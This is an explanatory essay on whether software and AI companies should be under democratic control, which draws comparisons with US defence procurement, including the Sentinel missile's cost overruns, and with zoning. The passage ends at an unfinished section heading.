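# Should technology companies be under democratic control? A comparison with defence contractors and zoning

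## What would it mean to put a company under democratic control?

Democratic control of a company is the public's power, directly or through the people it elects, to authorise, direct, stop or undo what the company does. The debate over whether software and artificial intelligence (AI) companies need it often starts from an interview on the CBS News programme *60 Minutes* that aired in November 2025. Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Altman runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." He had already told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation, as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

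In November 2026, people shared the year-old clip of the exchange again in posts and articles as if it were new. Bolt (2026) based an article on it, *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, for the conservative site Townhall, with "Here's Why That's OK" in the headline. Amodei had gone further by then, saying "We need to slow down" in September 2026 in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

The public can have some control over a company without electing its head, so Cooper's question, taken literally, proves little. Nobody elects property developers or the heads of defence contractors, private companies that make weapons or provide services for a state's armed forces. Yet elected governments decide what contractors may build and sell. Through zoning, the local law that divides land into districts and sets what people may build and do in each, they also decide what developers may put where. A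 more useful question is what the public can make Amodei and Altman do or stop them from doing. Whether their power is great enough to call for such control is a separate question, and it makes little sense to argue about it before it is clear what democratic control means.

The definition has four verbs because a public can hold some of these powers without the others. A town can refuse a permit for a warehouse, but it usually can't order the owner to build a library instead. To define "democratic", *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) borrows a test from political philosophy: a collective decision is democratic if it involves "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". An election passes this test because each voter has one vote, but a shareholders' meeting fails because votes are normally allocated in proportion to shares.

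AI companies often use "democratisation" to mean something other than democratic control. *Democratising AI* (2023) identifies four senses in which AI laboratories use the term: wider use of the systems, wider participation in developing them, wider sharing of the profits, and a wider say in governance. Only the fourth is about who makes decisions. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that control of large AI systems can hardly be democratised, because building them takes so much expertise, organisation and energy. It likens them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. But the comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, since governments license reactors, inspect them and shut them down even though few citizens could operate one.

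### Four things people confuse with it

**Ordinary regulation** is the most common tool of democratic control, and it was Amodei's own remedy. When he spoke, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. But the public may have little say in the rules that bind a company. Specialists may write them with the industry's help, and in bad cases the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as regulatory capture. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of seeking this after the company publicised a cyberattack that hackers had carried out largely with AI. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he wrote in reply to a worried senator, in a post that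 Rogelberg quotes.

Elected representatives can also vote to leave an industry alone, so light regulation doesn't prove that the public lacks the power to regulate. In June 2025 Amodei criticised a provision in a Senate bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. A national legislature that passed such a bar would be exercising democratic control while taking some away from the voters of every state.

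Regulation and control also differ in scope. A hygiene rule sets how clean a restaurant kitchen must be, but a town needs something like zoning to decide whether it wants a restaurant on a particular street at all.

**Control by whoever heads the executive** is easy to mistake for control by the people, because in a democracy the voters chose that person. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, shifted from one to the other within a few sentences in remarks reported in March (Fortune, 2026). He said decisions about whom a defence company works with should be "in the hands of the people", and that anyone who disagreed wanted a "corporatocracy". But when he turned to practice, he gave those decisions to the government, leaving it to tell him which customers he could have. He was commenting on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its AI, in which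 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk (CBS News, *Full interview*).

An elected president's order carries democratic authority. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described an order from President Trump that barred defence companies from buying back shares or paying dividends during periods of "underperformance". It also tied pay under future contracts to production speed and on-time delivery. Luckey compared this to grounding a teenager and approved of it as a temporary measure, since the companies depend on public money. Whether such an order amounts to democratic control depends on whether the legislature granted the power and can take it back, and whether a court can review how the president uses it. If none of these conditions is met, the companies answer to one office-holder, and the public has to wait for the next election.

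**Public ownership** changes who holds the shares and takes the profits. Two writers called for it in November 2026. Shammas (2026), in *Socializing the Stack*, argued that nationalisation could put good technology to better use, because workers, not billionaires, build it. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wanted the state to take over the AI companies and ruled out rescuing their owners. But ownership doesn't guarantee control. The managers of a state company can withhold information from parliament about as easily as private managers can, and the managers of a seized AI company would probably report to the executive first. A company may also have users in other countries. Shammas begins with Norwegians who have signed up for Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, which had around 15,000 subscribers in Norway at the end of 2025. If the United States nationalised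 Starlink, those subscribers would have no more say in it than they have now.

**Consultation** means asking people what they think while keeping the decision. Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale that shows where it stops and control starts. Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people:

| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|--|--|
| 0 | The company writes them alone. |
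| 1 | A democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens, makes recommendations. The company interprets them as it sees fit. |
| 2 | The process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
| 3 | The rules bind the company, which has no veto so long as they are feasible and within the agreed remit. |
| 4 | The company also gives up the choice of when to ask: a condition set beforehand starts a binding process automatically. |
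| 5 | Democratic bodies, checking one another, decide when and how such processes run. |

Level 1 is only consultation, even if the company runs it well. Level 2 gives the public weak control, because the company must follow a procedure to say no. From level 3 up, the public's control is real within its remit. A company can sit at different levels for different decisions. It might bind itself on persuasion but still decide alone what to build next, which may matter much more. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) likewise holds that democratic control raises questions about institutions and procedure that aggregated feedback cannot settle.

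Consumer choice, the freedom to refuse a product one dislikes, is a common answer to worries about technology companies, and it gives people less control than consultation does. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, distinguishes between having freedom and having influence. She could choose which stories to read on a screen without knowing why those stories had appeared. Refusing a product also does not help someone whose employer or child's school has adopted it.

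### Accountability and the four questions

People who want companies under control often say they want them "accountable", a word used so loosely that Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was studying whether the European Union's institutions answered to anyone, and he defined the term narrowly. An actor is accountable to an outside body, which he calls a forum, if it must explain and defend its conduct there, the forum can question and judge it, and it may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional body.

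A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but it isn't being held to account if no particular body can question the report. A company that invites comments before a launch is consulting people, but it doesn't owe them a justification afterwards. Consequences matter most to Bovens because the possibility of facing them, even if the forum never imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information. They can be fines, lost office, bad publicity or a veto, and they can come from somewhere other than the forum. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually can't punish anyone, but it can give its findings to a parliament that can.

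Accountability in this sense mostly looks backwards. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work that follows similar steps, also holds that it "basically takes place ex post", after the event. Control is the wider idea. For Bovens it means having power over someone, and it includes orders, laws and financial incentives that shape conduct beforehand. A test for democratic control therefore has to cover the permission as well as the reckoning, and four questions are enough to do it:

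- **Who authorises the activity?** This covers power exercised in advance, which accountability alone leaves out.
- **What can overseers see?** An actor's duty to explain itself is worth little if the forum has no way to check the explanation.
- **When can they stop it?** A veto before launch, a halt halfway through and a fine five years later are all consequences, with very different effects.
- **Who can contest the result?** Somebody has to be able to bring a complaint to a body with the power to judge it. For the control to be democratic, that somebody has to include the people who live with the outcome.

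Bovens designed his framework for public bodies, so it fits private companies a little awkwardly. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that delegated to it. A company is outside this chain unless a law, licence or contract connects it. A defence contractor is connected largely by its contract with a ministry, and a builder by a permit from a local authority. The four questions help identify what connects a software company to the chain, and how closely.

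### Permission beforehand, penalties afterwards

Suppose a homeowner wants to add a storey to her house. Under prior control, she needs a building permit before work starts. She sends drawings to the local building office, where an official checks them against the rules and refuses the permit if the beams are too thin. The official can do this before any damage occurs, and nobody has to prove harm. But every homeowner with a sound plan also has to pay for drawings and wait, and because the official is judging a building that doesn't exist yet, some sound plans will be refused and some unsafe ones approved.

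With after-the-fact control, a homeowner can add a storey as she likes, and her neighbour can sue if the extra weight damages their shared wall. The court can then assess actual damage rather than a prediction. But the neighbour has to notice the damage, show that her storey caused it, afford a lawyer, and hope that she can pay. Money may repair the wall, but it does much less for someone injured when it collapses.

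The two kinds of control overlap in practice. A homeowner who expects a lawsuit may put in thicker beams without anyone telling her to, and Bovens makes the same point about officials, who adjust their plans because they anticipate a bad verdict. The threat changes behavior only if people believe it. Most places use both permits and lawsuits to control building, and they rely more on permits where harm would be grave or hard to reverse. Making everyone wait for a permit is hard to justify where harm is small, easy to trace and easy to repair.

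### Three readings of the comparison

People on every side of the argument about technology companies cite defence contractors and builders, and they draw three different conclusions from them. Their disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about how far existing law already applies to software and how well public control over weapons and land works, which are factual questions.

One conclusion is that technology companies are already under the same sort of control, so nothing new is needed. Legislatures can pass laws about them, courts can penalise them, and governments can set terms when buying from them. Voters who want stricter rules can elect people who will write them. A company that obeys the law has left the big decisions with the public, much as Luckey says of arms makers.

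Others look at the same industries and see software as the exception. They find it odd that a homeowner needs permission to add a storey while a company can change how millions of people work or learn without asking anyone, and they would extend existing methods of control to software companies. Daly wants teachers and the residents near a proposed data centre to have a say. Aziz Huq, in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), thinks states and localities can use the powers they already have as a path towards national regulation.

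The third conclusion is that arms buying and zoning are under democratic control, and their results are an argument against it. A former Senate staffer told a reporter that "the last socialist systems in the world are in Cuba and the Pentagon," a line that introduces The Free Press' *Palmer Luckey and the Future of American Power*. The quip proves nothing by itself, but if public control has made weapons slow and expensive to buy and housing hard to build, anyone who wants to copy it for software has to explain why it wouldn't cause similar problems there.

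## Why might the power of software companies call for democratic control?

Public control of weapons and land has costs, and nobody should want similar costs for software without a good reason. The reason people usually give is that some software companies hold a kind of power that only the public can grant. Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. These companies set rules that other people have to live by.
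2. Those people can't easily leave.
3. Anyone with that kind of power over people needs authorisation from them.
4. Markets and share ownership don't supply it.

If all four premises are true, the companies lack an authorisation they need, and democratic control looks like the way to provide it. But an elected legislature may already have authorised what the companies do, either by passing laws about them or by choosing not to. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that existing law doesn't provide the authorisation, and critics often dispute that premise.

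The argument is about social networks, search engines, satellite and cloud services, and AI models that large numbers of people depend on. It doesn't apply to a firm that sells booking software to dentists, because such a firm doesn't govern anyone.

### Setting rules and swaying voters

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control. If I have power over you, I can shape your prospects, options and attitudes, and you can't do the same to me. Governing means using power to set, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works.

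Lazar concludes that the big internet platforms are rewriting copyright law without any authority to do so. Governments typically shield platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly, so the big platforms built software to find and remove it. Deleting a lawful video costs a platform less than a lawsuit does, so the software predictably removes lawful material too.

Software also lets one person's choice affect more people. When deciding whom to hold before trial, some American courts use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Lazar points out that the head of the company that makes COMPAS can influence these decisions across many jurisdictions by telling engineers to build in one idea of fairness instead of another. Previously, no individual could have such influence without going through legislatures and courts.

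*Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, by the political theorist Aytac, examines who gets seen online. In 2016 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers, and news organisations became much less visible. A year later Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of the traffic that news sites received from other sites. To reach readers, editors had to guess what would rank highly, although Aytac notes that many journalists still follow their own principles.

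He also argues that a ranking can't be neutral. If it reflects what users already like, minority opinions stay hidden and have little chance of winning a majority. If it promotes minority opinions, it misrepresents what most people think. Either choice depends on a view of what political equality requires, and a few companies currently make that choice for everyone.

Influence over voters is a less clear case of rule-setting than ranking posts or deleting videos, but it worries people more. Robert Bond and colleagues described the best-known test in *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (*Nature*, 2012). On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, about 60 million American adults on Facebook saw a notice with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. Around 611,000 users saw the notice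 without the pictures, and another 613,000 saw no notice. The researchers then checked public voting records for some 6 million of these people. Users who saw their friends' faces were 0.39% more likely to have voted than users who saw no notice, while the notice without faces made no difference. Including the indirect effect on users' friends, the team estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes.

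An effect too small for any user to notice thus added up to a large number of votes. The experiment encouraged everyone to vote, whatever their party. But a company that showed such a notice only in districts that favoured one party could tilt a close election, and voters would have trouble finding out. The experiment is evidence that Facebook could do this, but not that it ever did. The first premise has firmer support from ranking, deletion and court software, where companies actually set the terms.

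### How hard is it to leave?

As more people join a network, it becomes more useful and therefore harder to leave. Ted Lechterman, a political philosopher, makes this point in *Digital Technology's Democratic Deficits*, on the Blog of the APA. Amazon's customers can rate products, complain and boycott the company, but they have no vote on how it treats workers or uses its market power. Leaving doesn't always help, because someone who never uses Google still lives among people who do, and Google's results affect which ideas prevail around her.

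The second premise is much weaker for a consumer chatbot. A user who dislikes one can switch to a competitor in minutes, but she can't switch the software that an employer uses to sort job applications or a bank uses to judge her credit. Whether people can leave depends on whether they chose the product themselves, so they may be able to leave one of a company's products but not another.

Governments can also be captive to technology companies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and damaged its communications, Elon Musk offered the country free Starlink service. Alina Utrata writes in *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Musk disabled the service in one area during a planned Ukrainian attack, which forced troops to retreat. That account is disputed. Musk has said that Starlink was never active around Crimea and that he refused an emergency request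 to switch it on. Walter Isaacson, whose biography of Musk had described a shutdown there, accepted the correction.

In either version, a private owner decided where an army at war could use its communications, and the country's elected government could only ask him. Utrata adds that states once seized trains and telegraph offices in emergencies, but Ukraine couldn't send troops to seize a satellite. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the American government formal power over the supply but still gave Ukrainian voters no direct say.

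### What would make the power rightful?

Lazar thinks people should ask three things about any power: what it is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. Pointing to good results answers only the first question. A kind and wise dictator may run a country well, yet his subjects still have reason to remove him, because they aren't his equals and don't govern themselves. But if the people under a power authorised it and can withdraw it, they also have power over whoever holds it.

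He adds that secret authorisation doesn't work. If a town used a computer to pick 100 special litter constables at random, told only the people it picked and kept no record, you couldn't tell a constable who ordered you to pick up rubbish from an impostor. Lazar argues that the town would therefore have failed to give her authority over you. A reasonably competent citizen has to be able to find out who is governing, by what rules and with whose permission. Lazar doesn't think this requires a full account of how an AI model works inside. Where openness would help cheats or enemies, he would let companies and armies explain themselves to elected representatives in private.

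In *Artificial Sovereigns*, Rahman, a law professor and former federal regulatory official, starts from the idea of domination. In republican political thought, this means power that its holder can use arbitrarily because nothing checks it. He compares technology companies to the railways and industrial monopolies that American reformers confronted a century ago. The reformers left much of that power in private hands but checked it with antitrust law, public utility rules, regulatory agencies and trade unions. Aytac (2022) likewise sees a new type of domination in social media companies' power to regulate public communication.

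Rahman wants to make power contestable, so that the people under it can challenge it and get results. He asks for less than Lazar does. A closely regulated monopoly might satisfy Rahman even if nobody voted to let it exist, while Lazar would still want to know who gave it the right to govern. Rahman's tools range from public oversight to splitting companies up. One of his examples is barring Amazon from selling its own goods on the marketplace it runs for other sellers.

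He also argues that Uber and Airbnb are in effect changing how cities use their streets and housing without going through the public procedures that land-use decisions normally require. A landlord who turned a block of flats into a hotel would probably need permission from the city. If the same flats become holiday lets one by one through an app, the neighbours may face much the same change without a hearing.

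Being open and thoughtful may not be enough to earn a company the right to govern. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" on how its AI model, Claude, should behave. It ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that build products on Claude, and those businesses' instructions above users'. The legal scholar Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls it the most sophisticated document of its kind but thinks it fails. "Publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs," he writes. Lazar had welcomed an earlier, shorter version as a step towards explaining the company's decisions. Abiri worries that a longer and more careful document makes questions the public should be debating look settled.

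In another article, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense: power is legitimate when the people under it widely believe that it is rightful. By this test, a law that parliament had passed properly could lack legitimacy if it was unpopular. A popular company could be legitimate even if nobody had authorised it, so the same company could pass this test and fail Abiri's other one.

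People do seem more likely to think a decision is fair when they have a say in it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. A step-by-step explanation of the algorithm didn't make people think it was fairer, but being able to discuss and change its answer did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that participants tried other divisions and found the algorithm's was already the best.

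### Shareholders, competitors and governments

Shareholders vote, but few of the people who live under a platform's rules hold a meaningful stake in it. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, a special class of shares gives Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes. Giving employees votes would include more people but still leave out most of those who live under the platform's rules. As Lechterman points out, a more democratic Amazon might treat its staff better but still do little for customers, competitors or the towns around its warehouses.

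Competition is the other market remedy. Aytac considers breaking up the largest platforms but objects that people value a network partly for its size, so the smaller networks would be less valuable as places for public debate. Companies would still run each one. Letting users buy their own ranking algorithms would spread power further, but he fears it would also leave citizens with less common ground. His reasoning applies much better to social networks than to satellite internet, where a second supplier would have made Ukraine less dependent on Musk.

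Elected governments are the natural source of authorisation if markets can't supply it. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, argues in *The Tech Coup* (2024) that technology companies have taken over work that belongs to states, including much of cybersecurity, because governments let them. She wants governments to take that power back, partly by giving legislators independent technical advisers and holding companies that do public work to the same standards of openness as public bodies.

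Aytac trusts governments much less. A politician who controlled a platform's ranking could influence what voters saw about him, which Aytac compares to a defendant choosing his own jury. He proposes a Citizen Board of Governance for each of the largest platforms. Each board would have 51 paid volunteers, drawn by lot to reflect the population. They would serve for three years, with a third of them replaced every year. The country's ten largest parties would each appoint one expert to train and advise them. A board could freeze an algorithm, veto a new one or commission a replacement. It would have to justify its decisions in public, and courts could review whether it had stayed within its remit and respected free speech and equality law.

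Choosing a board's members by lot makes it hard to capture, since they have no campaigns to fund and no re-election to seek. But voters can't remove them, and for this reason the political theorist Cristina Lafont has argued that randomly chosen bodies shouldn't make policy. Aytac answers that his boards would take power from companies that are already unaccountable, not from parliaments. His plan still needs a parliament to pass the law that creates the boards, and it covers only the algorithms that rank and recommend posts and search results. Schaake's route therefore comes first in practice, even for people who share Aytac's distrust of politicians.

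### Objections and replies

One objection to democratic control is that people consent to the companies' power by using their products. On this view, billions of people who accepted the terms of service have approved the companies more directly than most voters approve a government. Lazar replies that companies can use the data one person hands over to draw conclusions about others who agreed to nothing. Lazar also argues that consent counts only if people can reasonably refuse, which they can't when refusing means giving up most of digital life. Aytac adds that people can want one thing as consumers and another as citizens, as a smoker may vote for a smoking ban.

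Despite these replies, consent still matters in some cases. An adult who picks one of several chatbots for her own amusement has consented in a fairly ordinary sense, so the public has less reason to intervene. The argument from consent fails when the user had no real choice or when the consequences fall on someone else.

**Requiring a vote would have stopped most inventions.** If voters had been asked in 1900 whether to allow cars, they might well have said no, because they would have seen the noise and danger at once, while most of the benefits were decades away. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that democratic control doesn't mean voting on every technical decision. He would focus it on which uses society permits or forbids, and sometimes on how a particular workplace uses a system, but would usually leave design and production alone. Cars in fact arrived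 without a vote, and governments later introduced speed limits and driving licences.

However, acting late can also do harm. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites Kentucky, where officials withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social workers had already lost skills and the automation of their work remained. Rahman accepts the trade-off more openly than most. He thinks preventing domination will sometimes mean giving up an innovation, and that society should be willing to do so. The objection therefore succeeds against a rule that every new product needs the public's permission, but it is much weaker against a power to stop or change a product once its effects are visible.

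**Existing democratic institutions already suffice.** In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) argues against the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that create injustice. He adds that it can overlook moral problems of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would instead make the agencies and officials who already act for the public more democratic. That is also a form of democratic control, so he disagrees with Aytac far more than with Schaake.

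Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, while granting that democratisation may have drawbacks. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* gives a more specific reply to sceptics, arguing that relying on outside democratic institutions underestimates how far AI already influences democratic processes. If platforms help decide what voters hear about them, elections become a weaker check on their power. Facebook's control over the visibility of news gives this worry some support.

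Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the actions of autonomous AI systems are escaping the distinction between legal and illegal, because the systems aren't legal persons and don't fear punishment. If he is right, neither better agencies nor citizens' boards will help. But his argument seems to apply to dogs too, which aren't legal persons either, yet the law holds their owners responsible. Legislatures can likewise hold companies responsible for what AI systems do, since the companies own the computers on which the systems run.

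Lechterman says a private company's duties depend on how well democratic institutions govern the basic rules of social life. Where they govern effectively, the company may run itself as it likes so long as it doesn't bypass them. Where they are weak, it mustn't exploit the gap, for instance by using its wealth to block regulation, and it should treat its power as temporary and help to hand it over. The strength of Himmelreich's claim of duplication therefore depends on the laws in force, which differ greatly between countries.

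**Voters know too little.** In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right not to be imprisoned because jurors ignored the evidence. Most voters don't make competent decisions, since one vote almost never changes a result and learning about policy takes time. Brennan would consider epistocracy, which gives more political power to people who know more. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the same choice for AI, between letting the people affected decide which values a system follows and deferring to experts in ethics.

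Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that groups can be wiser than their members. People who think in different ways make different mistakes, so a varied group may solve a problem that a few very able but similar people would miss. But if most citizens misunderstand how a chatbot works in the same way, adding more of them won't correct the mistake.

Brennan's own comparison suggests a remedy, because real juries consist of ordinary people who have heard both sides. Aytac's boards would similarly have rival experts attack each other's claims in front of the members. In this debate, the alternative to voters is usually a company's managers rather than a panel of neutral experts. Managers know the technology much better than the public does but have a financial interest in the answer.

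### Which public should decide?

"The people" can mean different groups. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, only those who must obey the resulting rules should. If an AI company rewrites its terms of use, its customers are subject to the new terms. A translator who loses work because those customers now use AI is affected, even if she has never used the product.

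Robert Goodin worked out what the wider principle implies in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Who a decision affects depends on which option wins, so nobody can list those people beforehand. It is therefore safer to include everyone whom any option might affect, which for most important decisions means nearly everyone in the world. Goodin accepted this reasoning, which points towards something like world government. As a second best, he suggested limiting what each country may do to outsiders, or making it compensate them.

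Being subject to rules is easier to establish and closer to what Lazar means by governing. But this criterion excludes the translator, and it doesn't single out one country either. Abiri notes that a team in San Francisco determined Claude's values, while people use it in dozens of countries. Ukrainian soldiers in 2022 were directly subject to Starlink's coverage decisions, but the legislature with the most legal power over the company was in Washington.

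Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the wider principle but narrows it in practice, because states are the main bodies that can enforce laws and they are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. He therefore suggests national citizens' assemblies to decide the broad purposes for which AI may be used, with separate bodies for high-stakes fields. In elderly care, for example, such a body might include older people, their carers, and care home staff and managers. Disputes between countries would go to international forums, though he expects it would be hard to make their decisions binding.

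Zoning and arms buying mostly avoid this problem because authority over them follows territorial boundaries. A town decides about its own land, and a national government about its own forces, even when the traffic from a new warehouse or the effects of a weapon cross the boundary. A software company can have users on both sides of every such boundary, and it usually applies much the same rules to all of them.

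## How do elected governments control defence contractors, and how well does it work?

The United States controls defence contractors mainly by being their customer. An American company that designs a ballistic missile has no buyer until the Department of Defense wants it and Congress pays for it, and selling weapons abroad requires a licence. The country has the world's largest defence budget and publishes a good deal about how it spends the money, so it is a fair test of the claim that arms makers are already under democratic control.

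### From an idea to a budget line

A weapon starts as a requirement, a document in which one of the armed services sets out what the weapon must do. Until recently, a council of senior officers from all the services had to validate it. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 ended that step and told the council to look for problems the services share, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. This should save time, but fewer people outside a service can now question whether it needs the weapon.

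Congress then votes on the weapon through two annual acts. The authorisation act sets out which programmes the department may run and on what conditions, and the appropriations act provides the money. President Trump signed the 2026 authorisation act, with $900.6 billion for the department, in December 2025 (*FY2026 NDAA*, by the law firm McCarter & English). In July, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House had passed its version of the next authorisation act by only 216 votes to 212.

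Lawmakers do change the department's budget requests. For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total within about $25 million of the president's $1.07 trillion request. But inside that total, the committee would spend almost $92 billion more than the discretionary request on areas it favours, such as munitions and shipbuilding. *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the committee's Republican majority, adds that nearly $69 billion would move from a one-time package into the annual budget. The committee wants steadier funding, but the change would also require the department to request the money each year.

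Congress also attaches conditions to defence spending. The 2026 act withholds travel and other funds until the Pentagon delivers an overdue study of space-based missile defence, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Good the Bad and the Ugly in the NDAA* (2025). It also forbids the Pentagon to buy missile interception as a private or subscription service. SpaceX had reportedly proposed supplying part of the planned "Golden Dome" shield on those terms, so the company would have owned that part and rented it to the government. Few legislatures have made such specific rules about a software company's business model.

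Annual budget votes can delay weapons purchases. When Congress misses its deadline, the department runs on stopgap funding that usually continues last year's spending and blocks new starts. For this reason, the Army ordered launchers for its third hypersonic missile battery six months late, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress.

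### Contracts and cost checks

Once the department has money, it writes a contract, and for a risky new weapon it usually agrees to cover the contractor's costs. Suppose the two sides expect a prototype to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $8 million minus a fifth of any overrun. If the prototype costs $120 million, the fee drops to $4 million and the government pays $124 million in total. The contractor has a reason to save money, but the public carries most of the risk. The Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, has a contract of this general type.

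When a contract has only one possible seller and one buyer, there may be no market price to compare with the contractor's. In 1962 Congress began requiring contractors to hand over their cost data before negotiating such contracts and to certify that it is accurate, complete and current. Separate accounting standards bar a company from charging the same overheads to two contracts, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency checks the books. In October 2024 Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million to settle allegations, including that it gave the government false cost data on contracts over about a decade.

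Recent changes mean that these rules, and the rules for the largest programmes, now cover fewer contracts:

| Rule | Earlier threshold | New threshold |
|--|--|--|
| Certified cost data | $2.5 million | $10 million, for contracts made after 30 June 2026 |
| Cost accounting standards | Linked to the cost-data threshold | $35 million |
| Full set of accounting standards | $50 million | $100 million |
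| Status as a major programme, with extra reports to Congress | $525 million for research or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars | $1 billion for research or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars |

The first figure comes from Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and the accounting figures from HKA's *Government Contracts*. The old definition of a major programme comes from the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), and the new one from GAO.

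The 2026 act also exempts "nontraditional" contractors from the cost-data rules and several other rules, which the law firm Haynes Boone calls the greatest change to current requirements. A company generally counts as nontraditional if it has done no work under the full accounting standards in the past year, so doubling the threshold for those standards should let more companies qualify.

### The Sentinel and the Nunn–McCurdy law

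In 1982 Congress passed the Nunn–McCurdy law to flag large cost increases in major programmes. If a programme's cost per unit rises at least 15% above its current baseline estimate, or 30% above the original, the breach is "significant" and the department must report it to Congress. If the cost rises at least 25% above the current baseline, or 50% above the original, the breach is "critical" and the department must end the programme unless a senior official certifies that it should continue.

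The Sentinel, which Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III missile, passed the critical threshold by a wide margin. The September 2020 estimate works out at about $78 billion, or $118 million for each of the 659 missiles GAO lists, so a critical breach began at about $148 million a missile. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the programme had passed that threshold. It first put the overrun at 37%, or about $162 million a missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%* reported that the figure was 81% by July. The new total was $140.9 billion, or about $214 million a missile.

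William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, then had to certify five things, which the Department of Defense listed when it announced the result:

- the missile was essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would do the job;
- the department's own cost analysts found the new estimate reasonable;
- the missile mattered more than the programmes that would lose money to pay for it;
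- its managers could control costs from now on.

He certified all five. "There are reasons for the cost growth, but there are no excuses," he said. But he also withdrew the programme's Milestone B approval, which had allowed it to enter full development, and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme.

Most of the extra cost came from the ground facilities rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos, but found many of them too old and decided in 2025 to dig 450 new ones. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 of these could go on land the Air Force doesn't yet own. By January 2026 the contractor had written only about 18% of the software, and GAO judged four of the 15 critical technologies mature. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported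 on 5 December 2026 that the new approval was close. The department still hadn't given that approval almost three years after the first warning, and Congress had kept funding the missile without a settled price.

The law therefore worked as a warning. It forced the Air Force to report the problem, produced a more realistic estimate and took away the programme's permission to proceed as planned. It is much less effective at stopping programmes. The person who certifies them works for the department that wants the weapon, and Congress doesn't vote on the certificate, though it can still refuse the money. Programmes that reach this point usually survive, but exceptions include the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, cancelled in 2008.

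The number of alarms fell from an average of 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. Better management may explain some of the fall. But the law doesn't apply to highly sensitive classified programmes, or to those on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Middle-tier programmes are supposed to finish within five years, and the law doesn't count them as major programmes, however much they cost. GAO found 23 large programmes on this route, worth at least $49 billion together, seven of which had joined since its last assessment.

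### Selling abroad and jumping the queue

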